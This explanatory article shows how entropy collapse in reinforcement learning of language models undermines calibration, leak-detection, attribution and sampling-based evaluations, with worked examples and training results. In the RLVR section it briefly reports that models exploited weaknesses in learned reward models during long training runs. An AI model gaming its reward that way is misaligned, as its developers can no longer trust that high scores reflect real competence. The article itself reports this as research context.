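# How entropy collapse in reinforcement learning distorts probability-based evaluation of language models

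## What probability-based evaluation measures

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece from those probabilities. Evaluators often study the probabilities as well as the finished writing. The probabilities can indicate whether a model was trained on a test question, how confident it is in an answer, or which part of its written reasoning influenced the conclusion. Some evaluators don't look at the probabilities directly, but collect many responses to one question and examine how they differ.

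These methods all need some spread in the probabilities. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good responses, often removes most of it. Entropy collapse is a large fall in the model's uncertainty about its next word during this stage. Taricco (2026) points out in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, that part of the fall is desirable because a model that learns to avoid wrong answers should become less uncertain. But a measure designed for spread-out probabilities can mislead, or carry almost no information, once a single outcome has nearly all the probability.

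### From logits to sampled text

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. The program then draws the next token at random from this distribution, as *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes. It adds the token to the text and computes new logits for the next position, until it draws a token that marks the end.

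In a hypothetical example that will recur, a model must answer a multiple-choice question with one letter, A, B, C or D. A base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, gives these options logits of 2.64, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Raising *e* to those powers gives about 14, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities are 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001. This distribution is near-deterministic, meaning that almost all its probability is on one outcome. Twenty draws from the base model give on average fourteen As, three Bs, two Cs and one D. Twenty draws from the trained model are all A about 94% of the time.

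Temperature, written T, is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. In the notation of *ARES* (2025), lightly simplified, with zᵢ for the logit of token i:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. Lower values sharpen the distribution and higher values flatten it. For the base model, T = 0.5 raises option A from 0.70 to 0.93, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.47. The trained model's distribution is much harder to flatten, and option A still has a probability of 0.91 at T = 2. Many systems also truncate the distribution, for example by drawing only from the k most likely tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes temperature reduction and truncation as ways to improve text quality while reducing diversity. The spread in a set of samples therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as on the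 model.

### Log-probability, token entropy and KL divergence

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token or a whole text. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean that the model found the text less surprising. For the base model in the example, option A has a log-probability of −0.36 and option D of −3.00. Because the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, the log-probabilities add up:

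ln p(y | x) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and yₜ its token at position t. A long text has a very low total log-probability even when every token is likely. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint log-probability of about −21, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a billion. Evaluators therefore often divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens.

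Token entropy measures the uncertainty of the next-token distribution at one position:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero entropy means certainty. For other values, raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options with the same uncertainty. The base model's four probabilities have an entropy of about 0.91 nats, comparable to 2.5 equally likely options; the maximum for four options is 1.39 nats. The trained model's probabilities have an entropy of about 0.02 nats, or 1.02 options. *ARES* points out that entropy is a property of the distribution and does not depend on which token is drawn, which matters when reading logs. If the base model draws A, the entropy at that position is still 0.91 nats.

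Papers on reinforcement learning usually give a single entropy figure for a whole model. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) uses the common definition, which averages token entropy over the positions in a response and then over responses and prompts. Typical values are small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run of a search agent in which the average fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. A low average can hide a few very uncertain positions. Punctuation and stock phrases are predictable almost everywhere, as Taricco notes, but the choice of a theorem or an intermediate variable may be very uncertain and may determine how the rest of the solution goes.

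Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise of someone who expects q when the outcomes come from p. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and it has no upper limit. Taricco also writes it as the cross-entropy of p and q minus the entropy of p, where cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that q gives to outcomes drawn from p. The order of the two distributions matters. In the running example, the divergence is 0.34 nats when p is the trained model and q is the base model. It is 1.16 nats when they are swapped, because the base model often draws B, C or D, and the trained model gives each of those a probability of one in a thousand. This second figure grows as those probabilities approach zero.

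When p is human writing and q is a model, cross-entropy is called log loss and is used to measure how well the model predicts human text. A model with a low log loss has to assign some probability to most of what people write. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes a model more certain of the text it generates (lower entropy) but worse at predicting human text (higher log loss).

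### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard condition, where the confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its chosen answer:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, in other words, 80 should be correct. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of questions, so evaluators sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the two averages in each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

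ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions, with accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. If a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.70 each and gets 70 right, its ECE is zero. If training then raises its confidence to 0.997 on every question and the number of correct answers to 80, its ECE rises to about 0.20, although the model has become more accurate.

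AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, deals with ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The symbols s⁺ and s⁻ stand for the scores of a correct and a wrong answer. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The model that gave 0.70 to all 100 questions has a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5, since every comparison is a tie. AUROC depends only on order, so a score can rank answers perfectly and still be far too high throughout. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compares ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on 18 combinations of models and datasets. Its best method had a mean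 AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

### Three levels of distribution

When a paper reports that a model's distribution has narrowed, it matters which distribution the paper means.

The next-token distribution concerns one position in one text. Logits and token entropy belong to this level.

The distribution over whole responses covers every complete text that the model could write for a prompt. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) warn in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that researchers often use "policy entropy" both for the entropy of this distribution and for the average token entropy in training logs. The first is much larger because it adds up the entropy at every token in a response. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average token entropy of 0.07 nats has a total of about 70 nats, equivalent to about 10³⁰ equally likely texts. A model can therefore be nearly certain at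 almost every position and still almost never write the same response twice.

The answer distribution gives the probabilities of the possible final answers, after adding together all wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define it with a function B that maps each response to its answer:

P(answer = k | x) = Σ p(y | x), over all responses y with B(x, y) = k

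A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and all of these count as the same answer. To estimate the distribution over answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample repeatedly at temperature 1, have a second language model reduce each response to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. They treat the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence.

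Grouping answers is easy when they are numbers or letters, but it can go wrong with free text. Hoche and colleagues measured how badly by running standard tools on several tests of 1,000 answer pairs each. Models that classify whether one sentence entails another gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, so a language model that always gives the same fact could look uncertain merely because its wording varies. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the fact in question, so it could miss real disagreement.

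In the four-option example, all three levels are the same because the entire response is one letter. They can differ once the model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes a final answer. For example, a model might reason its way to A in 70% of its rollouts (complete sampled responses), B in 15%, C in 10% and D in 5%. Each piece of reasoning ends in a clear conclusion, so the model then assigns a probability of 0.997 to the letter it has just argued for. An evaluator who reads the probabilities at that position correctly finds an entropy of 0.02 nats for the letter given that reasoning. Another who counts the answers across many rollouts also correctly finds an entropy of about 0.91 nats for the model's final answers overall.

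In real models, token entropy and answer entropy can change in opposite directions during reinforcement learning. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 responses per question from several models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and similar tasks. In ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Other models lost both kinds of entropy. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B had the same starting point, but Skywork-OR1-7B ended with lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) and slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

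*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports the reverse case. After training with GSPO, a method related to those described below, token entropy was 0.087 and answer entropy was 1.64 on one set of mathematics problems. On another set, they were 0.065 and 4.88. Each next token was nearly certain, but the model's answers still varied widely. These answer entropies are rough because they come from counting a limited number of samples. The entropy measured from 32 responses cannot exceed 3.47 nats, and Wu and colleagues count unfinished responses as a separate answer. The changes in ProRL and DAPO-32B are large enough that these limitations hardly affect the conclusion that average token entropy is a poor guide to how varied a model's answers are.

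A narrow answer distribution can also be concentrated on a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) computed answer entropy from 256 responses per question for two small models and found that it fell after training at every difficulty level, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On harder questions, the trained models often converged on an incorrect answer.

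Even at a single level, an entropy figure combines several kinds of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of the response distribution into three parts: uncertainty about whether the response will be right, variety among right responses, and variety among wrong ones. In the running example, if A is correct, 0.61 of the base model's 0.91 nats concern whether the answer will be right, and the remaining 0.30 concern which wrong answer appears. Losing either part lowers the total, so a drop in the total doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the model has lost. Yu and colleagues also trained models of two sizes with six methods and could not rank the results by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 61% and 71% on a set of mathematics problems. They ran each method only once per size, so small differences between methods may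 be due to chance, but the GTPO result shows that a model with near-zero token entropy is not necessarily broken.

### What four families of evaluation assume

Tests for leaked data aim to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They compare log-probabilities, assuming that a model gives noticeably higher values to text in its training data than to similar text outside it. These tests rely on differences between tokens and between texts, so if training pushes all the values towards zero, the two kinds of text become hard to tell apart.

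Evaluators use KL-based attribution to find the parts of a chain of thought that matter to the outcome. They hide one part, have the model recompute its next-token probabilities, and measure the hidden part's influence as the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. This assumes that the distribution can shift noticeably and that a larger shift means a larger influence.

Both calibration measures such as ECE and rankings by AUROC rely on confidence that rises and falls with the chance of being right on each question. The confidence may come from the next-token distribution or the answer distribution. If it is 0.997 for every question, it can't be used to distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones.

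With repeated sampling, an evaluator can take the majority answer among many responses, or restart the model partway through its reasoning to see whether the conclusion changes. A common summary figure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single question with success probability s and independent samples, it equals 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Evaluators assume that further samples will be new attempts rather than copies of the first. If B is the correct option in the running example, pass@10 is about 80% for the base model and about 1% for the trained model.

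Attributions and leak tests depend directly on token probabilities, while pass@k depends on how often whole responses succeed. A drop in the token entropy logged during training is therefore stronger evidence of problems with attributions and leak tests than with pass@k.

### RLHF, RLVR and GRPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. First, contractors write example responses, which the model learns to imitate. Next, contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the language model to score highly with the reward model. A penalty based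 on KL divergence discourages the model from drifting too far from the version that existed before this step. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), comparing outputs avoids the problem of inconsistent ratings, and using a reward model means that people don't have to judge every response.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a checking function that gives 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, consisting of mathematics problems and instructions that a program can verify. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, plus a reward for putting the reasoning in the required format. The company DeepSeek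 avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit weaknesses in such reward models during long training runs. Trained with only rule-based rewards, its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the RLVR algorithm behind many of the models in the evaluations that follow. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed it as a cheaper relative of PPO, which needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response i, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is its reward rᵢ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

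Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 12 of 16 responses are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, each correct response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all 16 receive the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the rewards provide no direction for learning. GRPO limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and it too includes a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a penalty weight of 0.04, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 responses, sampled at temperature 1, and a weight of 0.001. A weight that small does little to keep the model close to its earlier distribution as training moves probability towards rewarded responses.

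## How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

A right-or-wrong reward pushes a model towards certainty even when the model learns nothing new. Suppose the base model in the running example meets many similar questions and its probabilities are accurate: A is correct on 70% of them, B on 15%, C on 10% and D on 5%. If the model draws its answers from those probabilities, its average reward is 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.525. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.70. Moving probability from any other option to A raises the average, so training for reward alone pushes the model towards putting all its probability on A. As it does, its probabilities stop reflecting how often each option is correct.

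### What a KL penalty changes

RLHF and the original version of GRPO include a KL penalty. For a single prompt, with π₀ for the starting distribution over responses, R(y) for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty, training then maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

over all distributions π that add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best π. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives R(y) − β(ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant, and therefore

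π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, the exponential is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for correct responses and 1 for wrong ones, so the odds of any wrong answer against a correct one shrink by that factor. If A is correct, the odds of B against A fall from about 1 in 5 to about 1 in 100,000. The penalty also does little to keep the probabilities of the base model described above accurate. If the model cannot tell the similar questions apart, the average rewards of the four options are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the optimum gives A a probability of 0.9987 even though A is right only 70% of the time. With the weight of 0.001 used for *DeepSeek-R1*, the factor would be e¹⁰⁰⁰. GRPO rescales its rewards and training stops well before the optimum, so these figures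 show which way training pushes the probabilities, not the values they reach in a real run.

### Lost variety among correct responses

The same formula predicts that variety among correct responses should survive. They all have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies them equally and their relative probabilities don't change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't tie the model to the base model's proportions, and a model that always writes the same correct solution earns the same reward as one that writes a thousand different ones.

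Real runs nevertheless lose variety among correct responses, and there are several explanations. Dymetman's is that a network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, so training can only produce an approximation. Consider two possible approximations in a toy case with three correct outputs and two wrong ones. The first stays close to the ideal and is correct 93% of the time. The second puts 88% of its probability on a single correct output and is correct 98% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.064, the second scores better on the training objective.

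Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at how training gets to its end point. For a softmax over outcomes with probabilities p and advantages a, following the gradient of the average reward gives

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose two methods lead to correct answers, one with probability 0.40 and the other 0.20, and the remaining probability is on wrong answers. Both methods have an advantage of 0.40, but the right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so the ratio of the more common method's probability to the other's grows. As errors disappear, the advantages shrink and this growth slows, but nothing in the average reward reverses it. A KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio back towards the base model's, so Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable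 is too strong for training that includes one. Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. On a grid task with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled mostly on one, whereas the modified version covered all four.

Small samples add a further pressure, according to Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*. They show that with unlimited samples the KL-penalised optimum never lowers the probability of a correct response. With a group of G samples, the target of the update becomes

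π̂(oᵢ) = π₀(oᵢ) · exp(NᵢAᵢ / (βG)) / Z′

where Nᵢ is the number of times response type oᵢ appears in the group. For a type that doesn't appear, the exponential is 1, so its probability is simply divided by Z′. Take a common correct method with a probability of 0.60, a rare correct one with 0.05, and wrong answers with 0.35. A group of eight misses the rare method about two-thirds of the time. If it holds five examples of the common method and three wrong answers, Z′ is about 76 at β = 0.1, and the target for the rare method falls from 5% to 0.07%, although it is correct. A single update moves only part of the way. Fan and colleagues show that this suppression occurs whenever every sampled correct type was more likely than every sampled wrong one, which is typical of questions the model already handles well.

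The damage can also spread between questions because they share a network. When Fan and colleagues trained a small model only on the class "Persian", its accuracy on the held-out class "Siamese" fell. Accuracy fell faster when the trained and held-out classes were more closely related.

### Which updates lower token entropy

The arguments so far concern whole responses or answers, but training logs record entropy per token. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this per-token entropy falls. The result follows from the softmax in a few steps.

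Suppose an update changes the logit of each token v by a small amount δᵥ. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged, so only differences from the average matter. The probability of v changes by

Δpᵥ ≈ pᵥ(δᵥ − δ̄), with δ̄ = Σᵤ pᵤδᵤ

The entropy is H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ, and its change is −Σ Δpᵥ ln pᵥ − Σ Δpᵥ. The last sum is zero, since the probabilities still add up to 1. Inserting the expression for Δpᵥ leaves

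ΔH ≈ −Σᵥ pᵥ(δᵥ − δ̄) ln pᵥ = −Cov(ln p, δ)

The covariance is positive if the tokens whose logits rise most are the ones that were already likely. In that case entropy falls.

It remains to find δ. If each logit is a separate parameter, a step of size η along the gradient of the average reward changes it by δᵥ = η pᵥAᵥ, where Aᵥ is the token's advantage. Therefore

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, p·A)

Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do. In the running example, if A is correct, the advantages are 0.30 for A and −0.70 for the other options, and by the formula entropy falls by 0.111η. If D is correct, the advantages are 0.95 for D and −0.05 for the others, and entropy rises by 0.017η. Rewarding the unlikely option therefore restores some entropy, but the effect is much smaller and happens less often. If each option is correct as often as its probability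 implies, entropy falls by 0.064η on average. A model whose first guesses are usually good therefore loses entropy overall.

Real networks share their parameters between tokens, so the formula is only an approximation. Cui and colleagues tested it by training the open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, large early in training and small later, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was also higher on easy questions. Yu and colleagues ran a stricter test at the token level. Excluding one failed run, the covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases.

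The logged average entropy can fall partly because the share of correct responses rises. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong responses than in correct ones for all 12 models they compared. When they restricted the comparison to questions with enough responses of both kinds, the difference was statistically clear for 10 of the 12. Suppose correct responses average 0.10 nats and wrong ones 0.20. If the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, the overall average falls from 0.17 to 0.13 even though neither group's average changes.

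### How fast entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no KL penalty or other measure to preserve entropy. In each round, they collected eight responses to each of 512 prompts and discarded prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. Across runs of 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, these averages had reached 94% and 93%.

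Accuracy R and token entropy H followed a simple curve in these runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The formula gives a maximum accuracy of b − a, reached when entropy is zero. At low entropy, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so accuracy rises almost linearly as entropy falls. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for one model.

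This regularity doesn't establish that a model has to give up entropy to gain accuracy, because both quantities changed together over the same runs and nobody varied entropy independently. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, since teams that used other starting models or older samples saw different patterns.

### Accuracy without entropy loss

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in mathematics, on about 17,000 problems. They added an adaptive entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards uncertainty. The bonus is active only when entropy is below a target, and its weight grows for as long as entropy stays below the target. The target was the model's entropy before training, 0.37 nats.

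Entropy fell sharply at first despite the bonus, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy kept rising and reached 34.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 31.4% for plain GRPO. The two runs' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were almost equal, at 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% without it, up from 20.4% before training. Final entropy was 0.31 nats with the bonus and 0.018 without it. The model with the bonus improved about as much while keeping 17 times the entropy, so the curve found by Cui and colleagues describes what happens when nobody intervenes to keep entropy up, rather than a general law of learning.

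Entropy also did not reliably predict accuracy across the runs. Its rank correlation with average accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark and between −0.15 and 0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks. Its correlation with pass@64 in mathematics was positive but moderate. Jin and colleagues found that entropy was more closely linked to the diversity of the wording, and that models were more overconfident where entropy had fallen further.

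The collapse extended beyond the training subject, which matters for evaluators. Jin and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty about the tokens of the prompts themselves. The model had trained only on mathematics, but this uncertainty fell on instruction-following prompts as well as on competition mathematics, where it fell most.

### Clipping, repeated updates and narrow data

Jin and colleagues identified three parts of the training set-up that affect the speed and depth of the collapse. One is clipping, the mechanism by which GRPO limits how far an update can move the probabilities. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the response was sampled. For each token, GRPO maximises

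min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A)

Both ε values are usually 0.2. Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by more than 20%, the token no longer contributes to the update. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.90 can never reach it, since a 20% increase would take it to 1.08. The limit therefore mostly restricts rare tokens with positive advantages, which are the tokens that could restore entropy.

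Plain GRPO ended training with an entropy of 0.018 nats. Without clipping, entropy ended at 0.067, so ordinary clipping seems to make the collapse worse. Raising the upper limit, ε_high, to 0.28, a method known as Clip-Higher, left entropy at 0.54, higher than before training. Loosening the lower limit in the same way let the probabilities of rare tokens with negative advantages fall further, and entropy ended at 0.016. Tightening the lower limit gave 0.047.

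Entropy also falls without clipping, so clipping isn't the root cause. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. The updates after the first are off-policy, meaning they use responses from a slightly outdated version of the model. With only one update per batch, r is always 1 and clipping has no effect, yet entropy still fell to 0.12. It fell to 0.023 with two updates and 0.018 with four. The extra updates added less than one percentage point to average accuracy in mathematics. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* reports even lower entropy for the same model. It fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps, whether the model made one update per batch or eight. The single-update run in that paper used smaller batches and a higher learning rate, which may explain the difference.

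Narrow training data also lowered entropy. Training on the full set of 17,000 problems gave an entropy of 0.12 nats, a random selection of 616 gave 0.029, and 616 problems chosen from a few clusters of similar ones gave 0.024. Clustered selections gave lower entropy than random ones at four of five sizes, but most of the differences were small. Accuracy didn't follow entropy here either. The model trained on 616 clustered problems averaged 45.1% in mathematics, slightly more than the 44.1% of the model trained on the full set.

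Jin and colleagues attribute all three effects to the difference between positive and negative advantages. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers all the others. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so these updates mainly raise probabilities that are already high. A negative advantage does the reverse. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less.

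### Remedies during training

The oldest remedy is a fixed entropy bonus, but its weight is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not improve accuracy over other methods. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy stable, but it reduced accuracy. According to *STARE* (2026), which proposes its own remedy, sampling at a higher temperature during training only delays the collapse.

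Other methods change only the updates that lower entropy most. Cui and colleagues scored each token by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two results. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the mean score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Their Clip-Cov method randomly picks high-scoring tokens, equal to 2 in every 10,000 tokens in the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov instead applies a KL penalty to the highest-scoring tokens, which discourages large changes at those positions. When entropy had levelled off with plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov.

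Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, also trace the collapse to a small number of tokens. They argue that the model becomes overconfident too early at a few decision points in its reasoning, rather than losing uncertainty evenly across the text. They apply a KL penalty to about 5% of tokens, which improved results on mathematics benchmarks in models of several sizes. If they are right, average entropy over all tokens is a poor way to detect collapse, because the few choices that shape the answer can become fixed while the average barely changes.

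Other corrections rebalance the whole update. Jin and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens with positive advantages whenever entropy is below a target. *On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then scales up the updates that raise it and scales down those that lower it until the two totals match. If the total decrease is three times the total increase, the method multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1.5 and the entropy-lowering ones by 0.5.

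The table shows how several of these methods performed when Jin and colleagues used each to train the same model. Accuracy is averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Final token entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% |
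| Reduced weight for positive advantages, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Entropy varies by a factor of 60, while accuracy varies by less than four percentage points. The remedies clearly preserve entropy, but their benefit to accuracy is less certain. Cui and colleagues had reported larger gains on a different set of benchmarks. KL-Cov raised the average from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model may have more to gain from continued exploration.

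A remedy for entropy collapse can also fail outright. In one run by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on a set of mathematics problems within 400 steps. Its responses had grown to the maximum length and almost never contained a final answer in the required format. Nearly every response was wrong, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

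### Confidence as the reward

Some researchers lower entropy on purpose. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models without using correct answers. Their reward was the negative of the average token entropy, so a response received a higher reward if the model was more certain while writing it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME from 11.0% to 27.0%. Rewarding only correct formatting raised it to 15.6%, so better formatting doesn't explain the whole gain. The model was trained on the same 30 problems it was tested on, though without their answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with separate training and test questions, it gained only half a percentage point.

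This can work if a model is more often right when it is confident. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, examined what happens when training continues. One common version gives a reward of 1 to responses that agree with the majority answer of their group. If that answer has a probability of p, the KL-penalised optimum raises it to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

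At β = 0.1, an answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.9999, whether the answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive the probability of the first majority answer towards 1, provided the majority never changes and each update has some effect.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in two runs, one rewarding answers that matched the majority vote and the other rewarding correct answers. At first, the majority-vote reward worked as well or better. Later, the responses in that run kept agreeing more while accuracy fell, and entropy dropped faster than in the correct-answer run. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on 25 individual problems with an entropy-based reward. On 22 of them, the correctness of its top answer didn't change and only its confidence grew. Changing the training settings delayed the decline in accuracy but rarely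 prevented it, although training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable. A model trained this way can have very low entropy that reflects only its earlier preferences.

### How general the collapse is

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower entropy. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, an early forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared three OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned on highly rated examples, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompts asked for a random whole number up to 100. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and the RLHF model's answers were sometimes the most varied. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps entropy close to the base model's.

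The evidence was thin, covering only a handful of prompts with incomplete access to the probabilities. The post later acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy and worse calibration after this kind of training. A commenter also objected that token entropy does not measure similarity between whole texts, as when a model's stories are worded differently but all end in a wedding party.

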